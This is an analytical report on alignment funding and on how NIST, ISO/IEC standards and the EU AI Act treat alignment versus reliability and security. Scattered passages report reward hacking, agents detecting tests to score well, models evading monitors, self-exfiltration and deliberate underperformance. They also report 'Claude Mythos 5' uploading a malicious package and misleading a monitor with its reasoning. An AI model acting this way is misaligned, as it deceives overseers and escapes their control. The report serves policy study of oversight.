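In April 2022, ten months before NSF announced its safe-AI program, Open Philanthropy completed a funding round specifically for alignment. Its *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists 24 recipients, who shared $14,459,002. They received an average of about $600,000, less than the $800,000 limit for NSF's smaller grants. Seven worked on improving human feedback to models, seven on making models truthful and honest, and others on measuring and forecasting risks.

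Seventeen of the 24 were at US universities or similar academic institutions, the kind of applicant NSF's program accepted. NSF could therefore have drawn on academics who already had alignment projects. This weakens the explanation that hardly anyone in American universities was doing such work, although some of these researchers may not have needed more money by 2023.

The totals for this round also depend on how projects are classified. Open Philanthropy counted truthfulness as alignment, while the conference count grouped it with reliability. If the seven truthfulness projects each received an average grant, about $4.2 million would count toward alignment under the first classification and reliability under the second.

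Schmidt Sciences funds alignment research under the broad label. The first aim of its program *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* is to "characterize and forecast misalignment in frontier AI systems", meaning the most advanced ones. The program's 47 featured projects include one each on preventing reward hacking, whether models behave differently when observed, very high reliability for AI agents, and defenses against instructions that attackers plant in a model's input. Schmidt Sciences does not give funding amounts for these projects, so the share that goes to alignment is unknown.

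Schmidt Sciences uses the same words as NIST and the European Commission, but it wrote misalignment into its research agenda and then funded alignment projects, which is evidence that a shared heading alone doesn't push alignment out. NSF's call mentioned unintended objectives only as an example and required every applicant to measure a safety property. Such instructions may explain the difference in results better than the programs' names do. Another possible reason is that Schmidt Sciences, as a philanthropy, can choose a speculative subject without having to justify it to Congress.

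The largest sums are recent. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. These totals are for "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding", so the biggest philanthropic funder of alignment also publishes its spending under a shared heading.

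Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant went to Resolution, a new organization under the researcher Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment theory and experiments. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base amount, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. The base includes a small budget for grants to other alignment researchers. The base amount alone is more than seven times the whole 2022 round and more than five times the two-year budget of NSF's program.

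Coefficient Giving also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of models that may be misaligned. If this and Resolution's grant both count fully toward 2026, they make up roughly $230 million of a total above $1 billion. The alignment figure is probably higher because smaller grants would add to it, but the published total isn't enough to tell by how much.

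Coefficient Giving says the increase came mainly from its belief that transformative AI could arrive within a few years and its wish to prepare the field for other donors. It does not mention dissatisfaction with government programs. It also expects to keep rejecting good proposals, and says a shortage of staff is the main limit on its work. In 2026, then, the largest donor could not process all the alignment projects worth funding, and extra public money could have supported more of them. This does not establish that the same was true in 2023, when Open Philanthropy gave $5 million to NSF.

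Governments have rarely used alignment as the name of a program, though UK AISI now runs a £27 million fund for it.

### Whether alignment fell as reliability rose

The sources differ in what they count, so their amounts cannot be added together.

| Source | Period | Amount | Categories | Alignment separate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists | 2018–2022 | 10–15% of AI money from NSF's computing directorate | Robustness/safety, interpretability, fairness, privacy | No |
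| NITRD | 2022–2025 | $2.9–3.3 billion a year, including the 2025 request | Technical areas | No |
| National Science and Technology Council | 2020–2024 | None given | Nine strategies | No |
| Ideal-ist and EKT | 2021–2024 | €86 million | Three research topics | No |
| Toner and Acharya | Mainly 2010–2020 | 15,197 papers | Robustness, interpretability, reward learning | Partly |
| ETO | 2018–2023 | About 45,000 articles | One class | No |
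| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | 2019–2026 | 2,328 papers | 17 safety topics | Yes |
| Open Philanthropy | April 2022 | $14.5 million | Alignment, by research direction | Yes |
| Schmidt Sciences | Undated | None given | Mixed list of 47 projects | No |
| Coefficient Giving | 2024–2026 | $168 million, $351 million, over $1 billion expected | Safety, security and fieldbuilding | No |
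| Resolution | 2026 | $108 million, plus $52 million conditional | Alignment | Yes |

None of these series shows the amount of alignment work or money falling while reliability rose. Toner and Acharya's data come closest, because reward learning's share of their three topics must have dropped. Reward learning had a steady output in the early 2010s and then grew more slowly than the robustness groups, which contained almost no papers before 2014 and grew very quickly from about 2017.

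That drop is weak evidence of displacement. The number of reward-learning papers still rose, and most of the robustness papers were about attacks. The timing also suggests another cause, because robustness research began to grow around 2015, after two widely cited papers had introduced adversarial examples. The first US plan to group reliability, security and alignment came later, in October 2016. Researchers could test this striking new problem on an ordinary image classifier, and they would probably have pursued it under any heading.

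The conference papers and the philanthropic grants both show alignment growing, but neither includes public money that officials awarded under a shared heading, which is where displacement is most likely to show up. A second team could fill much of this gap for NSF with little work, because the Federation of American Scientists published its sample of 500 grants and how it classified them. The team could sort the same abstracts again with a separate category for alignment, then do the same for grants made since 2023. A fall in alignment's share would be the first direct sign of displacement in a government's research budget. If the share was already close to zero in 2018, the later program had little alignment funding to displace.

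## What technical standards ask of a safe AI system

The Federation of American Scientists counted NSF grants using NIST's definition of trustworthy AI, which does not mention goals. When technical standards include definitions like this, they affect more than research budgets. Engineers plan tests around standards, customers write them into contracts, and the European Union relies on new ones to support its AI Act. If a standard contains nothing about alignment, a developer can fully comply without doing any alignment work.

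### How a standard is made

ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, develop AI standards through a joint committee called SC 42. Their members are national standards organizations, which vote on whether to start a document and then comment on drafts. NIST, a US government agency, has no such members but also seeks consensus. According to its *AI Risk Management Framework*, NIST developed the framework over 18 months with more than 240 organizations. Companies use it voluntarily.

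Standard-setting favors properties that people can test. A product's maker, buyer and auditor have different interests, so a requirement does little to settle disputes between them unless all three would get the same result from checking it. Testers call whatever decides the result a "test oracle", which ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) defines as a "source of information for determining whether a test has passed or failed". The oracle might be a distance in meters for a braking test, and it is the correct label for an image classifier.

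ISO/IEC TR 24028, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020), defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". By this definition, a system with exactly the right goals would not be trustworthy if its developers could not show that it had them. When customers reward verified properties, developers have a reason to concentrate on those, much as workers in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model concentrate on measured work when it earns a bonus.

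Committees can also regulate things that nobody can measure, by setting rules for how an organization works. ISO/IEC 42001 covers AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews an organization uses to govern its AI. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) lists a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify these management systems. Because auditors examine the organization, it would not fail 42001 just because a product had an unintended goal, but it might fail if it had no working procedure for finding and handling such risks.

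### NIST's list

The 2023 NIST framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The first three are "valid and reliable", "safe", and "secure and resilient", and the other four concern accountability, explainability, privacy and fairness. NIST treats "valid and reliable" as a necessary condition for the rest. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) calls a system reliable if it performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. It calls a system safe if, under defined conditions, it does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment.

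A system with an unintended goal fails this definition of safety only if the goal leads to danger. The robot vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt and collects it again is safe by this definition. It is also reliable if its makers' requirement was that it collect dirt. NIST defines validation as confirming that a system meets the requirements for its intended use, so the vacuum cleaner could fail validation, but only if the written requirements include a clean floor.

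The words "defined conditions" can also exclude a dangerous case. Claude Mythos 5 put other people's property at risk when it uploaded a malicious package to a public repository, but its developers had defined the test conditions as a sealed network. An assessor could conclude that the model was unsafe, or that the test had taken place outside the conditions for which the model had been assessed.

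NIST's practical advice on safety includes simulation, testing, real-time monitoring, and the ability to shut down or modify systems that "deviate from intended or expected functionality". Someone has to notice the deviation first, and Mythos 5's written reasoning misled the monitor that Anthropic tried. NIST does not discuss systems that resist shutdown. It recommends drawing on safety work in transportation and healthcare, where engineers have seldom had to consider that possibility.

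The NIST framework sets no pass marks, even for reliability, and leaves the choice of metrics and "precise threshold values" to human judgment. For accuracy, it describes a good test as one that uses realistic test sets representing expected use, includes false positive and false negative rates, and documents the method. It gives no comparable guidance for checking which goal a system pursues.

### The ISO and IEC texts

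ISO/IEC 22989 supplies the vocabulary for the other documents. It defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives" (ISO/IEC, 2022). The definition assumes that the system's objectives are the ones people gave it. The standard also calls a system autonomous if it can change its intended domain of use or its goal without outside control, but it uses the term for a type of system, not a fault.

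TR 24028 defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". This definition covers harm from any cause, including a wrong goal, if the harm is serious enough. In the edition adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, which reproduces the ISO/IEC text, AI systems are expected to cause no unintentional harm to people, property, or social and cultural environments. This expectation is broader than NIST's definition of safety. TR 24028 also lists "improper specification" as a source of risk to manage, along with new security threats and bias. A developer following this advice would have to consider whether an objective was wrong, but would find no target level of risk, because ISO/IEC left levels of trustworthiness out of scope.

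TR 5469, published in 2024, deals with functional safety, the branch of engineering that uses protective systems to keep machinery in a safe state. It covers AI inside a protective system, conventional protection around AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a design tool. ISO/IEC wrote it because established functional safety standards either did not deal with AI or explicitly prohibited it. It defines safety as TR 24028 does, but limits harm to injury and damage to health, property or the environment.

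Functional safety engineers reduce risk in three steps, in order of priority: making the design itself safe, adding guards and protective devices, and informing users of the remaining dangers. TR 5469 concentrates on the second step and offers no methods for AI in the other two. Giving a system the right goal would most naturally belong to the first step.

A factory robot with an unintended goal could therefore pass, as long as a separate device reliably stopped it before it hurt anyone. This is a strength of the approach, since a guard that cuts the power works whatever the robot is trying to do. But engineers design each guard for a specific hazardous event, which they have to anticipate. ISO/IEC also warns that supervision may not be feasible when decisions are very complex or a system has learned new behavior. A human supervisor can also add risk. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver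 who takes over from a self-driving car because it seems too cautious, unaware of black ice on the road.

Two more specialized texts come closer to addressing alignment. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers "insufficiencies in the specification" that can lead to hazardous behavior, according to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025). A wrong objective is one such insufficiency, so a car with a dangerously misspecified goal should fail this standard. The newer ISO/PAS 8800 applies the same approach to AI in vehicles. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that developers derive their AI safety requirements partly from functional insufficiencies they identify during operation. An insufficiency therefore leads to a requirement only if developers identify it and it is hazardous.

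*Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) describes ISO/IEC TS 8200 as a basic framework of principles, characteristics and approaches for making automated AI systems more controllable. This addresses part of what alignment researchers mean by loss of control, but a system with the wrong goal could still satisfy a controllability requirement if it always gave up control when asked.

### Three requirements followed to a test

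TR 5469 includes a procedure for turning a desirable property into something a tester can check. Developers name the property, connect it to more specific topics and choose methods for each topic. They then derive acceptance criteria, such as a limit on uncertainty, and use them to argue that the remaining risk is tolerable.

The table applies this procedure to a camera system that watches a factory floor and stops the machines when someone is in danger. The numbers are invented.

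| Step | Changed conditions | Known attack | Intended goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Detect people in dim light and after a sensor is replaced | Detect people who wear stickers designed to hide them | Watch for danger on the whole floor |
| Method | Test on images taken in those conditions | Design stickers with a known attack algorithm | Check independently whether the system earned its reward |
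| Source of the right answer | A person's label for each image | The same label as without the sticker | None for goals nobody has thought of |
| Measure | Share of people missed | Share of stickers that work | None agreed |
| Limit | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | None |

A tester can check the requirement on changed conditions by measuring results, without knowing how the system recognizes people. If the system misses nobody in 3,000 independent images of people taken in those conditions, the tester can be about 95% confident that its true miss rate there is below 1 in 1,000. A system that missed exactly 1 in 1,000 would get through that many images without a miss only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

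Reliability is harder to test in AI systems than in ordinary software. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical edition of TR 5469, explains that the choice of training data replaces a written specification of what the system should do. An engineer therefore cannot trace an error to a particular statement in a specification. Adding training data to fix one hazard can also affect protection against another. Labeled test images let testers judge the results without a complete specification.

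A system that meets a requirement to resist attacks may still fail against later ones. Researchers have shown that stickers on physical objects can mislead a model, and TR 5469 recommends testing some defenses against examples from one attack algorithm. It also reports scenarios in which two well-known defenses failed. TR 24028 describes an arms race in which stronger attacks often defeat new defenses within weeks. Passing a test therefore shows resistance only to the attacks tested, but testers can add new attacks without changing how they score the result.

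TR 5469 suggests methods for meeting the requirement on goals but attaches no measure or limit to them. It discusses reward hacking by name, using the example of a camera system that earns reward for detecting people, so it follows them around and may miss critical events elsewhere. It suggests that developers either add an independent system to verify the camera's reward claims or train a separate reward function based only on the desired outcome.

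Developers can write a measurable requirement for a fault they already know about. If they know that the camera follows people, they can require that it never leave any part of the floor unwatched for more than ten seconds. This is a good requirement, and a tester can check it with a stopwatch. But it turns the alignment problem into a reliability problem, and it covers only the one unintended goal the developers have discovered.

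Testers lack a test oracle, a way to tell whether behavior is correct, for goals that nobody has thought of. Suppose every test scene has one worker in it. A camera that guards the floor and a camera that follows people will both point at the worker, so both pass. A scene with two workers in different places would distinguish them, but the tester would include it for this purpose only after guessing that the camera might be following people. An independent checker has a similar weakness because it needs its own description of danger. If that description is wrong in the same way as the camera's reward, the checker will miss the camera's error.

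Engineers could in principle obtain the oracle by analyzing the model to extract knowledge of its expected behavior that people can understand. TR 5469 describes this as one approach to verification. If engineers fully succeeded, they could treat the model much like conventional software. ISO/IEC considers this generally the more difficult approach, and says that the learned parameters of complex models such as neural networks are often too complex to understand or verify.

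### Generative models and agents

Most of these texts were written with classifiers, robots and vehicles in mind. Since then, standards bodies have turned to generative models, which produce text or images, and to agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In July 2024, NIST published a profile of its framework for generative AI. The profile gives guidance on managing risk but sets no pass mark. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) describes it as a way to help organizations identify the risks specific to generative AI and choose actions to manage them.

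In February 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation started a program on AI agents. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three lines of work: industry-led standards and US leadership in international bodies, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST says the program is needed partly because of a lack of confidence in agents' reliability and their ability to work with other systems. It asked the public for information on agent security and for comments on how to identify and authorize agents. An authorization standard could limit the damage from an agent with the wrong goal by restricting its permissions, but none of the three lines of work is about finding out what goal an agent has.

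The most specific new standards work is on security. NIST has drafted a profile that applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI and is preparing sets of security controls for AI systems. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* reports that the draft also covers using AI for cyber defense and resisting attacks that use AI. A proposal at ISO/IEC, whose voting period closed in November 2025, would add notes on AI to the Common Criteria, an established scheme for evaluating the security of computer products. Alignment researchers have no comparable evaluation method to build on.

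Functional safety is also moving from guidance to requirements. TR 5469 is a technical report, which gives information and advice but imposes no obligations, according to *ISO/IEC TR 5469* by the certification company Nemko Digital. Part 1 of its successor, the TS 22440 series, will set requirements for terminology, risk factors, methods and system architecture, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from Germany's standards body, DIN. Part 3 will contain examples. It was still a committee draft when the comment period closed on April 11, 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

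The new series could close part of the gap if its drafters turned the passage on reward hacking into a requirement with a method and a limit. A broader change is unlikely because the scope is the same as before, according to the British standards body BSI. BSI also states that the drafters come from SC 42 and an IEC committee on functional safety. They are well suited to specifying a protective device, but may have less reason to investigate the goals of a language model that controls no machinery.

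*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026), a research proposal rather than a standard, is the closest match to the missing measure. It suggests scoring an agent on its whole sequence of actions, including how often it does something unsafe, whether it asks for confirmation before acting, and whether people can interrupt it. The proposal presents these figures as possible evidence for functional safety analysis under TR 5469. Bostrom recommended interruptibility to the White House as one of four research topics in 2016, about ten years before this paper proposed it as a metric.

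These measures would catch much misaligned behavior. Anthropic's simulated exercise already did this by counting the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, and a committee could set a limit on the share of such runs. But the measure depends on a list of unsafe actions and on the agent behaving in the test as it would in use. An agent that recognized the test could get a perfect score while pursuing the wrong goal. The proposal would therefore give standards bodies a usable requirement for agents' conduct, but they would still lack the oracle for agents' goals.

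### Why alignment has no requirement of its own

The texts give limited support to the idea that the broad label caused the imbalance. If it had, committees should have treated work on reliability as enough to ensure safety. NIST lists reliability, safety and security separately, and none of its definitions of these terms mentions goals. The definition of safety as freedom from intolerable risk is also older than the grouping. TR 5469 takes it from a 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the main functional safety standard, and TR 24028 takes it from a 2014 ISO/IEC guide. The committees applied an existing engineering definition to AI, and would probably have done so even if no government had used "AI safety" to cover alignment.

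The label could still have had a weaker effect. A list that includes "safe" looks complete, so a committee reviewing it may overlook that it leaves out goals, as the Federation of American Scientists' analysts apparently did.

The ISO/IEC experts left alignment out of TR 5469 mainly because they had no established way to test for it, not because they thought reliability covered it. TR 5469 accurately describes reward hacking and suggests remedies. It also discusses safe exploration and changes in data, which correspond to two more of the five problems that Amodei and colleagues set out in 2016.

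The lack of a test explains why standards have no pass mark for alignment, but not why they contain so little else about it. Standards cover other properties under their own headings without an agreed test. NIST admits that fairness is hard to define because views of it differ among cultures, but still makes it one of the seven characteristics. ISO/IEC has published separate documents on bias and on how to treat it. Testers can at least assess fairness by comparing error rates between groups, so accountability is a better comparison with alignment. It concerns who answers for a system's actions, and NIST includes it without suggesting any number to measure.

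TR 24028 recommends risk management even for areas with "no recognized measurements of quality". A committee could have applied that advice to alignment with a rule about process, such as one requiring developers to list ways a system might satisfy its stated objective but defeat its purpose, test for each one, and have an outside team look for more. An auditor could check that the developer had done this work without knowing the system's goal. ISO 21448 shows that experts can write rules for faulty specifications, at least for faults that make a vehicle dangerous.

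NIST has published the feedback it received while developing the framework, which could help a researcher weigh the two explanations. The researcher could count the respondents who asked for a requirement about unintended goals and compare their requests with the final text. If many asked and NIST left the subject out, the lack of a usable test would be a likely reason. If hardly anyone asked, it would be more plausible that "safe" already seemed to cover the subject.

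NIST is now revising the framework and has another chance to add such a requirement, but its instructions concern other matters. The notice on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) reports that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) lists this revision among the agency's tasks, along with developing the science of measuring AI models and evaluating them for national security. One task mentions "alignment", but there the word refers to whether Chinese models agree with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points.

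## What the EU AI Act requires for each problem

The EU AI Act is a good test of whether regulators concentrate on what engineers can measure, because it has rules relevant to reliability, security and value alignment. European lawmakers adopted it in 2024, and its aim, according to the European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, is to foster "trustworthy AI". One set of rules covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications, score exams or assist in surgery. Another covers general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. The high-risk rules cover reliability and security but barely address alignment. The rules for the most capable general-purpose models cover alignment as well, and they took effect first.

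### Article 15 and high-risk systems

Article 15 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to ensure an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life (European Commission, *Article 15*). The provider must state the accuracy levels in the instructions for use. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example by having a backup. If it keeps learning after it goes on sale, the provider must limit the risk that biased outputs will distort what it learns next. The system must also resist attacks such as poisoned training data and adversarial examples.

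A system with the wrong objective can meet all these requirements. Suppose an employer wants to find applicants who will do a job well, but the developers train a system to predict whom past managers hired. It predicts those decisions correctly 95% of the time, works on unfamiliar CV formats, and ignores keywords that applicants hide in white text. The system is accurate, robust and secure, but it selects for the managers' preferences, which may have little to do with good work. If those preferences were discriminatory, the provider might find the problem by following the Act's rules on bias. If the managers just liked long CVs, the provider would have to notice the mistake through its general duties to manage risks and arrange human oversight.

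The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, lists what the high-risk requirements address: bias, "unpredictable model behaviour", poor robustness or accuracy, attacks and lack of transparency. Unpredictable behavior could include some alignment failures, but the hiring system's behavior is entirely predictable. Lawmakers knew that a system can have objectives nobody wrote down, since they defined an AI system as one that works toward "explicit or implicit objectives". The ISO/IEC vocabulary, by contrast, describes the objectives as defined by people. Although the Act's definition includes implicit objectives, Article 15 imposes no duty concerning them.

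The provider has to produce evidence that the system complies. *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, suggests documented error rates, reports of robustness tests under difficult conditions, and cybersecurity tests. Some products also need a conformity assessment by an outside body. Among the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately from products, this requirement currently applies only to biometric systems.

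Providers can demonstrate compliance more easily by following harmonized standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Authorities presume that a system meeting such a standard complies with the corresponding part of the Act. Providers can also satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by meeting those of the EU's separate cybersecurity law for digital products.

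Even for reliability, the Act sets no numerical threshold for what counts as "appropriate". Article 15 only requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems in these provisions and in the corresponding ones for general-purpose models.

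### Article 55 and the most capable models

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, providers of these models have four duties:

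- evaluate the model, including by testing it as an attacker would;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- report serious incidents and possible corrective measures;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

These duties mention neither "alignment" nor "control". Both words appear in the Act's preamble, which guides interpretation but creates no duties. There, *Recital 110* includes "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks that international work has identified. It also lists a model's reliability and security among the factors that influence systemic risk. A provider that read only Article 55 could concentrate on attacks and say little about the model's goals.

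Companies can voluntarily sign the Code of Practice to demonstrate that they meet Article 55. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drafted its safety and security chapter, and the Commission published it in July 2025. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The chapter defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists misalignment, deception and power-seeking among its possible causes.

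For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how harm could occur, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. Before putting the model on the market, it must then decide whether the risk is acceptable and report its reasons to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must also specify how the company intends the model to behave, which lets officials compare the intended behavior with the test results.

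The experts therefore wrote a rule for alignment without waiting for an agreed way to test alignment. The estimate of harm may be a word such as "moderate", and an official does not need to know the model's goal to check whether the company followed the steps and gave good reasons. The standards committees left out this kind of process rule.

The Code also requires a company to find each of the four risks acceptable separately, as well as the overall risk, so excellent protection against hackers would not make up for a poor assessment of loss of control. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a funder can similarly protect hard-to-measure work by judging it separately from easy-to-measure work.

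Measurement still influenced what the Code requires. For each of the four risks, a company must define measurable levels based on what the model is able to do. It may add what the model tends to do, but it does not have to. One level for loss of control might be that a model can disable a monitoring program in half of test runs when testers ask it to. Testers can count those successes, but it would be much harder to measure whether the model would disable the monitor when nobody had asked.

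This is a sensible precaution for weaker models, because a model that cannot evade oversight is unlikely to escape control whatever its goals are. It is less useful once a model can evade oversight, and the company must then rely on safeguards or on evidence about what the model would choose to do. Claude Mythos 5, whose written reasoning misled a monitor, could evidently evade oversight in some respects by July 2026.

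The Code does require some of that evidence. Testing must include an open-ended search for unexpected behavior, and the Code warns that a model may detect a test and deliberately do badly. Companies must also give outside evaluators access to a model's written reasoning, if there is any, unless the model is about as safe as one that has already been assessed. But the Code gives no method for determining a model's goals, and each company sets its own limit for acceptable risk.

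The duties under both articles compare as follows, with the Code's interpretation of Article 55.

| Provision | Problems covered | What the provider must show |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15, accuracy | Reliability | Accuracy levels, in the instructions for use |
| Article 15, robustness | Reliability | Resilience to errors and faults; control of harmful feedback |
| Article 15, cybersecurity | Security | Measures against attacks on the system and its data |
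| Article 55, evaluation | All three | Documented tests, including simulated attacks |
| Article 55, systemic risk | All three | Reasons why each risk is acceptable |
| Article 55, incidents | All three, if the harm is serious | What happened and how to correct it |
| Article 55, cybersecurity | Security, and part of alignment | Protection against theft of the model, including by the model itself |

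The last row includes alignment because the Code's definition of insider threats covers AI models as well as disgruntled employees. A security team must therefore consider the risk that a model will try to copy itself out of the company's computers. Reliability matters less under Article 55 than under Article 15. The Code lists "lack of performance reliability" as one of ten tendencies that can contribute to systemic risk, after two kinds of misalignment. A chatbot's ordinary mistakes would matter only if they could cause harm on a very large scale.

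The maximum fine for breaking either article is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives these figures for general-purpose models, and myctrl.tools' compliance guide *Art. 15 Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* gives them for high-risk systems. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million for neglecting either accuracy or the risk of losing control.

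The burden of proof depends on how a provider tries to show compliance. A provider that meets a harmonized standard is presumed to conform. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and the 2026 amendment confirms that codes give no presumption of conformity. A provider that follows the Code may therefore still have to persuade the AI Office that its assessment was good enough, and one that doesn't follow it must demonstrate another adequate way of complying.

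### Which duties came first

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), in a timeline updated on October 21, 2026, shows that the high-risk duties have fallen well behind. If regulators gave priority to what they could test, these duties should have started earlier.

| | High-risk systems | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Main articles, in the original numbering | 44 (Articles 6–49) | 6 (Articles 51–56) |
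| Harmonized standards, October 2026 | One published, the rest in development | None requested |
| Main supervisors | National authorities; the AI Office for some systems | The AI Office |
| Duties apply from | December 2, 2027 (listed uses); August 2, 2028 (regulated products) | August 2, 2025 |
| Fines possible from | The same dates | August 2, 2026 |

In December 2026, the AI Office can fine a company for failing to assess loss of control, as Article 55 requires, but nobody can yet fine a company for breaking Article 15.

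Late standards largely caused the delay. In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. The first harmonized standard appeared in October 2026 and deals with quality management, meaning how a provider organizes its work. The two bodies were still developing the others, so no harmonized standard yet covered Article 15's central requirements.

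Lawmakers responded with the 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which they published on July 24, nine days before the duties for listed uses would have begun. It postponed those duties by 16 months and the duties for products by a year. The main reasons they gave were the missing standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The amendment also removed machinery from the Act's direct requirements, so the Commission must add corresponding rules for AI in machinery to machinery law by August 2028.

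The reliability rules may have been delayed partly because reliability is easy to test. Lawmakers expected engineers to turn it into detailed technical standards, which committees need years to agree on. Nobody could write a comparable standard for alignment, so the Commission used a less demanding code, which its experts finished in nine months.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the postponement only bought lawmakers time without fixing this. If many companies agreed that the demands were excessive, political pressure may also have contributed to the delay, because the high-risk duties affect far more businesses than the systemic-risk duties. The Code's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet the systemic-risk duties.

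### How much effort each set of rules receives

The Act neglects alignment less than a count of its articles suggests. The high-risk chapter has 44 articles, about seven times as many as the general-purpose chapter, but much of the difference is administrative. Many of the 44 cover the bodies that assess products, the obligations of importers and distributors, and registration. Only Articles 8 to 15 set requirements for the systems themselves, and one of these covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity together.

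Standards are better evidence of unequal effort. The Commission updated its request to CEN and CENELEC in June 2025, almost a year after the final Act was published with a chapter on general-purpose models. By October 2026, it had still not asked for standards on those models. It recommends the Code instead, which it considers comparable to a harmonized standard as a practical tool. But no European committee is responsible for working out how to measure loss of control.

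The AI Office's staff is small for its task. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported in late July that the unit responsible for evaluation had 36 people. Three days later, McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reported that the office was adding 38. Even if all of them joined the evaluation unit, it would have 74, fewer than the 100 that the Code's drafters recommended for the AI safety unit in 2025. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

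These totals do not count alignment staff separately. The staff who supervise general-purpose models also deal with weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, and according to McNeil's report, the new team also watches for sexually explicit material and fake images. National authorities will enforce most high-risk duties, so a fair comparison would also have to count their staff in all 27 member states. Many of those authorities were set up late.

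The 2026 amendment could make accuracy checks and loss-of-control assessments compete for the AI Office's time. It makes the office solely responsible for supervising most AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. From December 2027, this will include checking that high-risk systems in these groups comply with Article 15. If the same officials have to review both accuracy claims and loss-of-control assessments, they may give the accuracy claims more attention because those claims are easier to settle.

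Lawmakers included some protection against this. The office must have adequate resources, although these depend on the EU budget. Outside bodies will carry out the required pre-market assessments at the provider's expense, and the office can recover the cost of investigating companies that break the rules. By October 2026, the Commission was already facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

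Enforcement of the general-purpose rules has begun cautiously. The AI Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model for its own tests and order a company to reduce a risk, but it prefers to start with technical discussions. The European Commission says that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026. If the office published how many of its questions concerned loss of control and how many cybersecurity, outsiders could see which problem gets its attention.

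### Whether product law delayed the alignment rules

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. It sorted AI by how dangerous each use was, and a general-purpose model fits this scheme badly because it has no single use. The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament added the chapter during negotiations, and it was in the final text of July 2024. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had made such models much harder for lawmakers to ignore.

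The product-safety approach therefore probably delayed the drafting of alignment rules by up to three years. It is less clear that the approach delayed when those rules took effect. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its first prohibitions applied in February 2025, six months before the duties for general-purpose models. Even if the 2021 proposal had included those duties, they could hardly have applied much earlier. Drafting them earlier would mainly have given the Commission time to include general-purpose models in its 2023 request for standards.

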